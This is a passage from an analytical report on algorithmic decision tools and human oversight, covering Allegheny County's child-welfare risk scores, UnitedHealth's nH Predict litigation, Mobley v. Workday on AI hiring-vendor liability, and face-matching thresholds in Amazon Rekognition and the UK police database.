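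The county and the developers then sorted the scores into risk bands. Under the rules that Gerchick and colleagues studied, a household fell in the high-risk band, where investigation was the default, if anyone in it scored at least 18 and at least one child was under 16. The county recommended against investigating if everyone scored 12 or less and every child was at least 7. It made no recommendation for other families. These rules put 33% of Black households in the high-risk band, compared with 20% of other households. The county changed the bands several times while using essentially the same model, so a family's treatment could change even if its score did not.

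Gerchick and colleagues asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's fullest defence is in an earlier document, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019). The county had asked two ethicists to review the planned tool, and it endorsed their view that declining to use the tool would itself be ethically troubling because it was more accurate than the county's existing decisions. That is a serious argument for using a model, since screeners without one also make mistakes. But greater accuracy doesn't settle whether removal is the right label or whether one child's score should represent a family, just as the accuracy of Optum's care-management model in predicting cost didn't settle whether cost was the right label.

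The county deserves credit for openness, though. It commissioned outside evaluations, disclosed the software fault and gave its critics the data and weights they needed. Outsiders know far less about the insurer's model.

### A prediction of how long a patient will stay

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits. After a hospital stay, a patient who needs daily nursing or rehabilitation may go to a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer reviews how long it should keep paying.

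UnitedHealth has used naviHealth to manage this care since July 2019, and bought the company in 2020. naviHealth belongs to Optum and has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the company's model, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others.

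UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that estimates the length of a patient's stay, likely physical progress, and needs after discharge. By the company's account, care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, use it to plan ahead, for example by arranging help at home, and to help set the date for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. At that review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor.

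UnitedHealth says that coordinators may approve care but only doctors can deny it, and that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company employs about 1,500 coordinators to review continuing stays and about 122 such doctors.

Even on this account, the prediction helps determine when somebody asks whether the patient should leave, and a patient reviewed a week earlier can lose coverage a week earlier. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway.

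These written rules favour the patient, because a coordinator can extend a stay alone but needs a doctor to end coverage. On paper, coordinators had more freedom to overrule the prediction than Allegheny's screeners had to overrule a high score.

### The alleged 1% target

STAT alleged in 2023 that managers had taken away much of this freedom. That July, it reported that employees had complained in 2021 that people higher in the organisation were blocking attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

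In November, STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman alleged that naviHealth aimed to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. They cited internal documents for the target, and former employees who said they could be disciplined or even fired for missing it. The company said the prediction was only a guide. In December, STAT reported a directive to scrap internal rules on rehabilitation care, while federal officials were preparing to audit Medicare Advantage insurers' denials.

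For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so such a target could only work as an average over many patients. If a coordinator has 50 patients whose predicted stays average 17 days, the total is 850 days and the margin is 8.5 days. One patient who needs ten extra days would exceed that margin unless another left earlier than predicted. The coordinator could still approve the ten days, but would have to make them up from other patients' stays or explain to a manager why the target was missed.

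A good model's predictions might match the average stay without pressure from managers, because its errors in both directions would roughly cancel. But if managers enforce the match, it no longer shows that the model is accurate. Retraining the model on those stays would make this worse, because it would learn from discharges that its own predictions had hastened. Allegheny's tool has a similar problem with removals.

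Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* says the series relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records. That is better evidence than complaints from a few unhappy employees, but no court has tested it. It also doesn't show how many patients lost care they needed.

### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Potter reports that his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care.

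In its latest reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that medical records show Lokken's fractures, that somebody appealed on his behalf and that his later care was not covered. It denies nearly all the claims about the algorithm.

The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that the complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients lost coverage, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 9,980, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The true share of wrongful denials could be far below 90%, but with so few appeals, most wrongful denials would stand.

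In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can consider whether the company kept that promise. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argue that they paid premiums for a review process that nH Predict replaced. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the court does not have to decide whether each denial was medically right.

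UnitedHealth tried to limit the documents it had to hand over, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, largely sided with the families. It requires the company to name the people who designed nH Predict and to produce documents on the tool's goals and on whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators since November 2017, which could show whether anyone lost pay or a job for missing the alleged 1% target. It does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules, so the case may reveal more about how managers used the model than about how the model works.

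The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as a model, so the increase doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The court expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, it gave the families' experts more time and asked both sides to propose later dates for other steps. By the end of that month, it had not approved a class action or ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's care.

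### Time, information and penalties

| | Allegheny County | naviHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Score of 1 to 20 and a risk band | Predicted length of stay, among other estimates |
| Written rule | A supervisor must agree not to investigate a high-risk family | A coordinator can approve more days, but only a doctor can deny them |
| Pressure to follow it | Need for a supervisor's consent | Alleged 1% target, with discipline for missing it |
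| Evidence on overrides | Staff did not investigate 34% of flagged calls | Employees' accounts of blocked attempts |

The two organisations differ in much more than their rules. An insurer saves money when a patient leaves early, whereas a county must pay for each investigation prompted by its score. But the comparison suggests that the right to overrule a model matters only if staff have the time and information to use it and don't expect to be punished for doing so. The coordinators probably had the information, since they worked directly with patients and facilities, but if STAT's sources are right, they had no protection from penalties.

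Even someone with full formal authority to overrule a model may not have time to use that authority. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed can't meaningfully disagree with the software.

Information about the case seems to matter more than information about the model. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises research by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that Allegheny's screeners knew little about how the tool worked and made a game of guessing its behaviour. The screeners could still correct many of its errors because they could read families' records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the model's inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

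Staff with plenty of freedom can also make little use of the model. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score conflicted with their own judgment, they tended to say that it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context, and they seldom changed their decision. They may often have been right, but caseworkers who always have a reason to dismiss the score will also dismiss it when it is correct.

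The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how much authority staff really have. Staff may rarely override a model because it is excellent or because they are afraid to, and they may override it often out of careful judgement or simple habit. A more useful measure is whether they override the model more often when it is wrong. In Allegheny, staff overrode 34% of all flagged calls but 43% of the wrongly flagged ones. Any organisation that finds a fault in its model could run the same comparison on its own records.

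Giving staff a real say can be expensive. Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. When the algorithms worked badly, the caseworkers did the repair work, as Duke's nurses had, while short of time and under pressure from the organisation. One simple tool, built around the caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of trauma, led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions staff needed to use it properly.

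## Workday and the question of who rejected the applicant

MultiCo's recruiters could argue with the people who built their hiring model because they all worked for the same company. An employer that buys its hiring software usually has no such colleagues, and the vendor's model may be sorting applicants for thousands of other employers at the same time. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, a Californian company that sells a recruiting product of this kind. Since 2023 Workday has been fighting *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit by job applicants who say its AI discriminated against them. No court has decided whether it did. But both sides have had to set out which choices the vendor made and which the employers made, and the courts have begun to rule on which of those choices a vendor can be liable for.

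### How a hiring platform divides the work

Workday Recruiting covers hiring from the job listing to the new employee's arrival. In a 2025 court filing, Workday compared it to Microsoft Word because every customer buys the same product and decides how to use it. The employer writes the job posting, chooses what information applicants must provide, and switches functions on or off. It can also add knock-out questions and have the software reject anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. Workday's example is an applicant who won't move to where the job is. The rejection email can go out immediately, and Workday says no AI is involved.

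The applicants object to three functions that do use AI. One is Candidate Skills Match, which extracts the skills from the employer's posting and the application, compares them, and shows the employer a grade for the match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists the possible results as strong, good, fair, low, pending and unable to score. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the other two. Spotlight measures how well an application matches an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants and suggests them to recruiters. Both came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Fetch can't reject anyone in the usual sense, but a past applicant it never suggests may miss a chance at a job without learning of it.

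Suppose a 55-year-old woman applies for similar jobs at a hospital, a bank and a supermarket chain, all of which use Workday. The hospital has a knock-out question about night shifts, and the software rejects her for her answer. The bank has turned on Candidate Skills Match, and a recruiter with 400 applications opens only the ones it rates as strong and rejects the rest in bulk. The supermarket chain has turned the AI off, and a recruiter reads her application and prefers somebody else. She gets much the same email from all three. The hospital and the supermarket chain made their own decisions. The bank's recruiter decided to open only the strong applications, but Workday's model determined which ones those were.

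Workday says that its customers work in these different ways, and that some consider only candidates recommended by someone they know. It adds that an employer can always read every application and ignore anything the AI produces. The bank's recruiter could have opened all 400 applications, but the function was presumably turned on to avoid that. KEYT, a California news station, reported in 2025 that Workday promoted HiredScore's AI as a way to reduce recruiters' screening time.

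### A suit against the vendor alone

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. Some rejections arrived in the early hours of the morning. One came from a company where he was already doing the same job as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

US federal laws against job discrimination by race, age and disability mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer. But the laws define an employer to include the employer's "agent". Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 and let him revise it. That April, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, told the court that the new version made a plausible case that Workday was an agent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday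 Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024) reported in July that Lin had agreed.

Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because, as she explained in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. That left disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. To prove it, the applicants have to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

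Lin reasoned that employers traditionally decide whom to reject, and that if they delegate that decision, the law makes no distinction between a person and software. She wrote that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She illustrated the limit of a vendor's liability with a spreadsheet. If an employer used one to sort applicants by date of birth and rejected everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because it would have contributed nothing to the choice.

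At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Mobley's main evidence was his record of unsuccessful applications, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many there were. By the applicants' estimate, people submitted 266 million applications through Workday in 2023 and received 24 million job offers, or about one offer for every 11 applications. At that rate, the chance of getting no offers from 100 applications is about 1 in 13,000. But Workday says that Mobley testified that he could document or recall only 20 unsuccessful applications, and the chance of 20 failures in a row is about 15%. Both calculations assume that the outcome of one application is unrelated to the outcome of the next, which is unrealistic because the same gap in a CV can put off every employer who sees it.

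### Who counts as not recommended

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. The preliminary decision mainly allowed the applicants to notify others who might want to join. A Workday spokesperson told KEYT that it was a procedural ruling that relied on allegations, not evidence, which is a fair description.

The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person, with a result that was not a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Members don't have to show that they would have got the job, or even that they were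 qualified for it, although that could matter if they later ask for damages.

Workday argued that nobody could belong to such a group, because it does not recommend, screen out or assess applicants. Lin replied that Workday advertised AI-driven job recommendations on its own website, and that a low grade from Candidate Skills Match could well count as denying an applicant one. She left open whether a "good" or a "fair" would count too, and told the two sides to work it out. The lawsuit therefore needed its own cut-off. Many more people can join if only "strong" counts as a recommendation than if "good" and "fair" do too.

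Lin also distinguished what Workday's AI does from the criteria an employer chooses. The collective excludes people whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria, even if Workday's software did the screening. It would not cover the 55-year-old's rejection by the hospital, but it could cover her rejection by the bank.

That line is harder to apply to the job posting. Suppose the bank's posting asks for experience with a program that colleges have only recently begun to teach. Candidate Skills Match extracts that skill and gives many older applicants lower grades. The bank wrote the requirement and Workday built the model that turned it into a grade, so each can blame the other. Lin recognised this problem but left it for later in the case, when she held that the court can use common evidence to examine how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from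 Workday's algorithms.

Workday also objected that the group was far too big. The order quotes its statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period. Other accounts describe the same number as applications processed, and in a declaration filed with Workday's brief, an executive said that customers *received* more than 1.1 billion between 2020 and 2024. None of these figures measures the size of the collective, since one person can send hundreds of applications and, as Lin pointed out, the estimate ignored the limits in the definition. A little over 15,000 people had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Workday's filings.

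In July 2025 Lin added Spotlight and Fetch to the case. Workday objected that HiredScore's product ran on a separate technology platform, but Lin focused on whether the software scored or screened applicants. Workday could leave out a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI to score or screen anyone. In December the court approved a plan for notifying people, according to Charap and Houri's summary of the case.

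### Who holds the evidence

To prove a disparity, the applicants need to compare the grades of older and younger people, Black and white people, and so on. They asked for Workday's own bias tests and the data that Workday's customers hold on applicants. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over either, according to the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

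Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the bias-testing data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was to get legal advice and not to run the business, and that it had given none of the data to a regulator. Workday had also published a fact sheet that mentioned its bias testing, and the applicants argued that it couldn't advertise the tests and then keep them secret. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege.

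This also affects employers, who weren't parties to the dispute. An employer deciding whether to turn on Candidate Skills Match presumably wants to know how it grades older applicants. Workday can say that it tests for bias without sharing the results, and it has a legal reason to withhold them, since showing privileged material to outsiders can end the privilege. The employer can still compare outcomes among its own applicants if it knows their ages and has enough of them. A large employer might manage this, but a firm that hires six people a year could not.

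As for the applicants' records, CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data. The contract lets Workday disclose the data under a court order, and in 2025 Lin relied on that exception to conclude that Workday could probably obtain the information it needed to notify people. Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday legal control of the data for the purposes of the applicants' request, because Workday had no right to demand the data from its customers. The applicants had meanwhile sent subpoenas to other organisations, some of which told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

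The applicants did get some documents about Workday's own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its staff, so Beeler thought the documents might show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for customers' records, since documents about one company's staff can't show how the model graded applicants to thousands of other companies.

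Other rulings in 2026 concerned which laws apply. Workday had argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Lin disagreed in March. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up the March order as "not much, carry on". In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question straight to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

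The June ruling on California law matters more for the question of who decides. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin relied on an earlier case about a company that medically examined job applicants, and held that California's employment law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that this protection can extend to applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states. The applicants had alleged that Workday designed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters, and according to HR Dive, Workday did not challenge this. An applicant in Ohio who applied to an employer in Texas could therefore have a claim in California, because the vendor made and ran the model there.

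Lin also allowed one applicant's disability claim, based on asthma and having survived cancer. The applicant alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave as a sign of poor health. But Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right because it uses the same tools on its own job candidates. She did so because the applicants had added the theory without permission, so the ruling doesn't settle whether it has merit.

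### Workday's case that it decided nothing

The applicants have also asked to represent classes in a class action, a request that BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) covered in September. The classes would cover alleged discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability, and could include millions of people because class members are usually included unless they opt out. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the request and to break up the existing age collective.

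Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three functions and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and recruiters and managers at each employer then decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court would have to judge separately for each job whether it acted as an agent, which would make a group lawsuit impossible. It also says that for the great majority of people who joined the age collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

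Workday's most striking argument is that the applicants' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged functions and from nearly 500 that had not. If Workday's count is right, more than four in five of these employers weren't using the AI that the applicants blame.

That seriously weakens any argument from personal experience, because applicants can't see which functions an employer has turned on, and many have apparently been guessing wrong. It is much weaker evidence on whether the functions discriminate. Most applications fail with or without them. Suppose a function cuts an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 5%. Older applicants would get a rejection or silence 90% of the time from employers without the function and 95% of the time from employers with it. That would be a large disparity,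 but nobody could detect it by reading statements from people who mostly didn't get interviews. Detecting it would require the interview rates for each age group, with and without the function.

The applicants don't seem to have those rates. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. If so, that is a serious gap, because applicants in a disparate-impact case must prove both the disparity and its cause. The gap is partly due to the division of labour between Workday and the employers, since the employers hold the records and Workday's contract keeps it from demanding them. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years as a rough guide to age.

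Workday says it made none of the decisions, and the applicants respond that employers delegated the screening to its model. They say employers rely on the model's rankings, and that in many cases an applicant can't advance without getting past them. A recruiter who never opens a low-graded application has formally made a decision, but without learning anything about the person. Lin has held that the applicants don't need to show that the software rejected anyone by itself, because taking part in a decision is broader than making it alone. She accepted this as a legal theory, and the applicants still have to show that employers used the grades that way.

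Lin has scheduled a hearing on Workday's two requests for 9 March 2027.

### An agent the employer cannot inspect

One problem with calling Workday an agent is that an agent normally works under the control of a principal, the person or company it acts for. Employers can't look inside Workday's model or supervise it as it grades each application, so it is hard to see how they control Workday.

Federal employment law doesn't define "agent", so the legal scholar Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that courts should use the term's ordinary common-law meaning, as summarised in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a reference work that American courts often follow. Under that definition, the principal must agree to the relationship, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under its control, and must either consent or simply do the work. An employer agrees when it signs Workday's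 contract and uploads its postings, and the screening serves the employer's hiring, which leaves only control in doubt.

A vendor can therefore object that it is an independent contractor. On this view, if the customer can neither direct nor monitor the vendor's rules, the vendor is selling a service on its own terms, and the law on agents doesn't apply to it.

Chang replies that the name the parties give their relationship doesn't determine whether it is an agency, and that control doesn't require supervising every judgement. Under the *Restatement*, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement, and a right of control counts even if the principal never uses it. A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent. The client can't tell the lawyer how to interpret a statute, but can give instructions about the case and end the relationship. An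 employer can likewise cancel Workday's contract, turn functions off or reconfigure them, audit the results and overrule a grade. Chang calls the arrangement "functional control inversion" because the vendor's algorithm does the screening while the employer has the right to control it. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

The reply is persuasive up to a point, and it makes Workday's position awkward. Workday stresses that customers can configure, disable or ignore its AI. This supports its claim that employers make the decisions, but it also helps to show that employers have the control that agency requires. Workday does better to use the spreadsheet comparison and argue that its customers control so much that they have delegated nothing. It would be harder to argue at the same time that they control too little for Workday to be their agent.

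The option to turn the model off looks weaker than the other controls on Chang's list. A small employer is entitled to do it but, like a hospital that can't test Epic's thresholds, has no good way of finding out whether it should. The entitlement may still be enough under the law of agency.

Chang then asks how much of the decision the vendor makes. A company that supplies a searchable list of candidates, without scoring or filtering them, only provides a tool. Software that rejects people before anyone looks at them makes its vendor an agent. Recommendations fall between the two, and Chang's test is what recruiters do with them. If recruiters are free to disagree with a grade but almost never do, a low grade has the same effect as an automatic rejection. As evidence of this, applicants could point to a vendor's advertising about the time its product saves, or to figures showing that nobody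 below a certain grade gets an interview.

An employer's knock-out question can reject an applicant within minutes without any AI, as Workday pointed out in 2025, so the fast rejections Chang cites don't make Workday a clear case of software that rejects people by itself. If Workday describes Candidate Skills Match accurately, the tool makes recommendations, and the test is what recruiters do with them.

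That creates a problem for the applicants because, on Chang's test, Workday could be an agent of an employer whose recruiters follow the grades blindly but not of one whose recruiters ignore them. Workday made nearly the same argument to the court in November. Lin's 2025 order offers the applicants a way around this, since she held that they had a common complaint regardless of how much weight each employer gave the grades. But she was applying the lenient standard for sending out notices, and Workday is now asking her to look at the evidence.

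Changes in federal policy may matter less than they seem to. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. In January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that none of this undermines the agency theory, because the theory rests on the statute's wording and the common law. But with less federal enforcement, applicants have to rely more on private lawsuits, which are slow: Mobley's is nearly four years old and is still about who may join it.

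Vendors also warn that liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can decide by contract who pays. But such a contract could undo much of the effect of holding vendors liable. A small business on a standard subscription has little bargaining power against a vendor with more than 10,000 customers, and might agree to cover the vendor's losses from a model it has never seen.

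### Treating the score as a report

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, largely avoids the question of who decided. Eightfold, another hiring-software vendor, gives employers recommendations for a human recruiter to review, which Chang suggests made it a weaker target for the agency theory. The applicants' lawyers, who include the former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, sued instead under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They argue that an applicant's score is a consumer report, the legal category that covers credit reports and background checks.

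The Act has long applied to companies that inform a decision without making it. A credit bureau doesn't decide who gets a loan, but it must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and investigate disputes. An employer must get an applicant's permission before using such a report, and provide a copy before rejecting them because of it. If applicant scores are consumer reports, the vendor can't defend itself by saying that the recruiter made the decision. Unlike the EU ruling on German credit scores, this theory doesn't require the score itself to count as the decision.

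It is hard to tell whether a vendor meets the Act's definition, which covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. A vendor can say, as in the spreadsheet argument, that it only gives employers software for analysing applications they already have. The answer may depend on how much information the vendor adds from elsewhere.

Even a complete victory would give applicants limited help against a biased model. Someone can correct a wrong job title in a report, but it's much harder to prove that a "low" match is inaccurate, and a model can disadvantage older people even when its records are accurate. The right to a copy of the report might help more. Workday's strongest point against the 15,000 people in the age collective is that hardly any of them can show that its AI scored them. If employers had to send applicants their scores before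 rejecting them, applicants would know whether the AI had scored them.

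## Face-matching thresholds: Amazon's default and the UK police database

Unlike job applicants, who know that they applied, people whose photographs are in a police database can be compared with suspects thousands of times a month without hearing about it. British police search a national collection of about 19 million photographs taken when people were detained. A threshold determines which of those people the software shows an officer as possible suspects. In 2024 police chiefs raised that threshold because the software was biased, but they reversed the decision a month later because their forces were getting fewer leads.

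### How a face search works

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that face-matching software turns the features of a face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs, and gives each photograph a similarity score. In a retrospective search, which takes place after a crime, an officer might upload an image from a shop's security camera and get back the stored photographs with the highest scores.

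Without a threshold, the search returns somebody even if the suspect has never been arrested, because some stored face is always the closest. A threshold lets the search return nobody. Raising the threshold removes wrong matches but also some correct ones.

A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how likely the suspect is to be in the collection and on how many photographs the software searched, since a larger collection contains more people who look like the suspect.

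### The dispute over Amazon's default

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, an Amazon image-analysis service whose customers included police. It assembled 25,000 arrest photographs and searched them for all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. The software falsely matched 28 members to people in the arrest photographs.

Amazon answered that police should use a threshold of 99%, and that it had found no false matches at that setting against a collection of 850,000 faces. The collection was 34 times as large as the ACLU's, which makes the result stronger. But a police force would also need to know how many correct matches it would lose at 99%. The ACLU replied that Amazon's own default was 80%, and that Amazon's earlier examples had used settings below 99%.

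Both sides could be right about their numbers, because they had tested different settings. They disagreed about who should change the default. Amazon had a reasonable point, since Rekognition was a general-purpose product and the customer knows what a search is for. An app that sorts holiday photographs might work badly at a 99% threshold, so no single default suits every customer.

However, some customers are much more likely than others to notice that a default is wrong. Photo app users will complain if the threshold is so high that the app misses pictures of their relatives. A police force whose threshold is too low gets more names to investigate, and nothing on the screen shows which of them are wrong. The worst consequences fall on people who never chose the product. A vendor that knows police use its software therefore has good reason to set the default for police and let photo apps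 lower it, or to make every customer choose a threshold before the first search. Either option would take the vendor little work. Advice in the documentation is a weaker safeguard because it reaches only customers who read it.

Amazon could forbid uses of Rekognition as well as advise on them. In 2020 it barred police from using the software for face matching, at first for a year and later indefinitely.

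### Testing the police database

The UK police threshold isn't an unchanged vendor default. The Home Office, the interior ministry, bought an algorithm from Cognitec for the Police National Database, which all UK police forces can search. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 face searches a month.

In the written parliamentary answer *Police*, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2025) called the Home Office "the provider of the system" and police forces its users. In a March 2026 answer, also titled *Police*, Jones said that a chief constable sets the face-matching threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the forces' national body. The Home Office neither sets the threshold nor issues guidance on it.

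The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how it photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It then searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The collection also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

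With no threshold, the software almost always found people who were in the collection, ranking the right photograph first in all but three searches. The table shows the results after the laboratory applied a threshold. The hit rate, equivalent to sensitivity, is the share of searches for people in the collection that found them. The other columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the collection still returned a match.

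| Threshold | Hit rate | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
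| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is very imprecise, because the test included only 60 Black women and false matches for white women were rare, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The false-match rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41.

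Lowering the threshold shrinks the ratio between groups' false-match rates but makes false matches far more common. At 0.70, Black women's rate was only about five times white women's, but nearly three quarters of the searches for Black women who weren't in the collection returned a false match. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed false matches for every group, but the software was then less likely to find Black volunteers (87%) than white (91%) or Asian (98%) volunteers.

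A false match harms the person in the stored photograph, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect, but does no direct harm to the suspect.

These percentages don't carry over directly to police searches. The police collection is about 100 times as large as the test collection, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike, and false matches overall could be much more common. The police collection also has a different make-up. If it resembles the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 69% of the photographs show white men and 1% show Black women. It would then contain more than 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test collection did, but only about six times as many of Black women, so the gap between groups could be smaller in real searches than in the test.

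### A threshold that lasted a month

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to Jones's January 2026 answer, *Police*. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use internal NPCC documents to describe what followed.

The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month is a drop from about 14,000 to 3,500. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

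The value of what the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads pointed to the right person. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Suppose the same were true of police searches, and that every match above the new threshold was correct. The 14% of searches that still returned someone would then be nearly all of those that could find the right person, perhaps 15% of the total. Another 41% of searches would have returned only the wrong people at the old threshold. On these assumptions, almost three quarters of the searches that had returned someone at the old threshold gave the police no useful lead.

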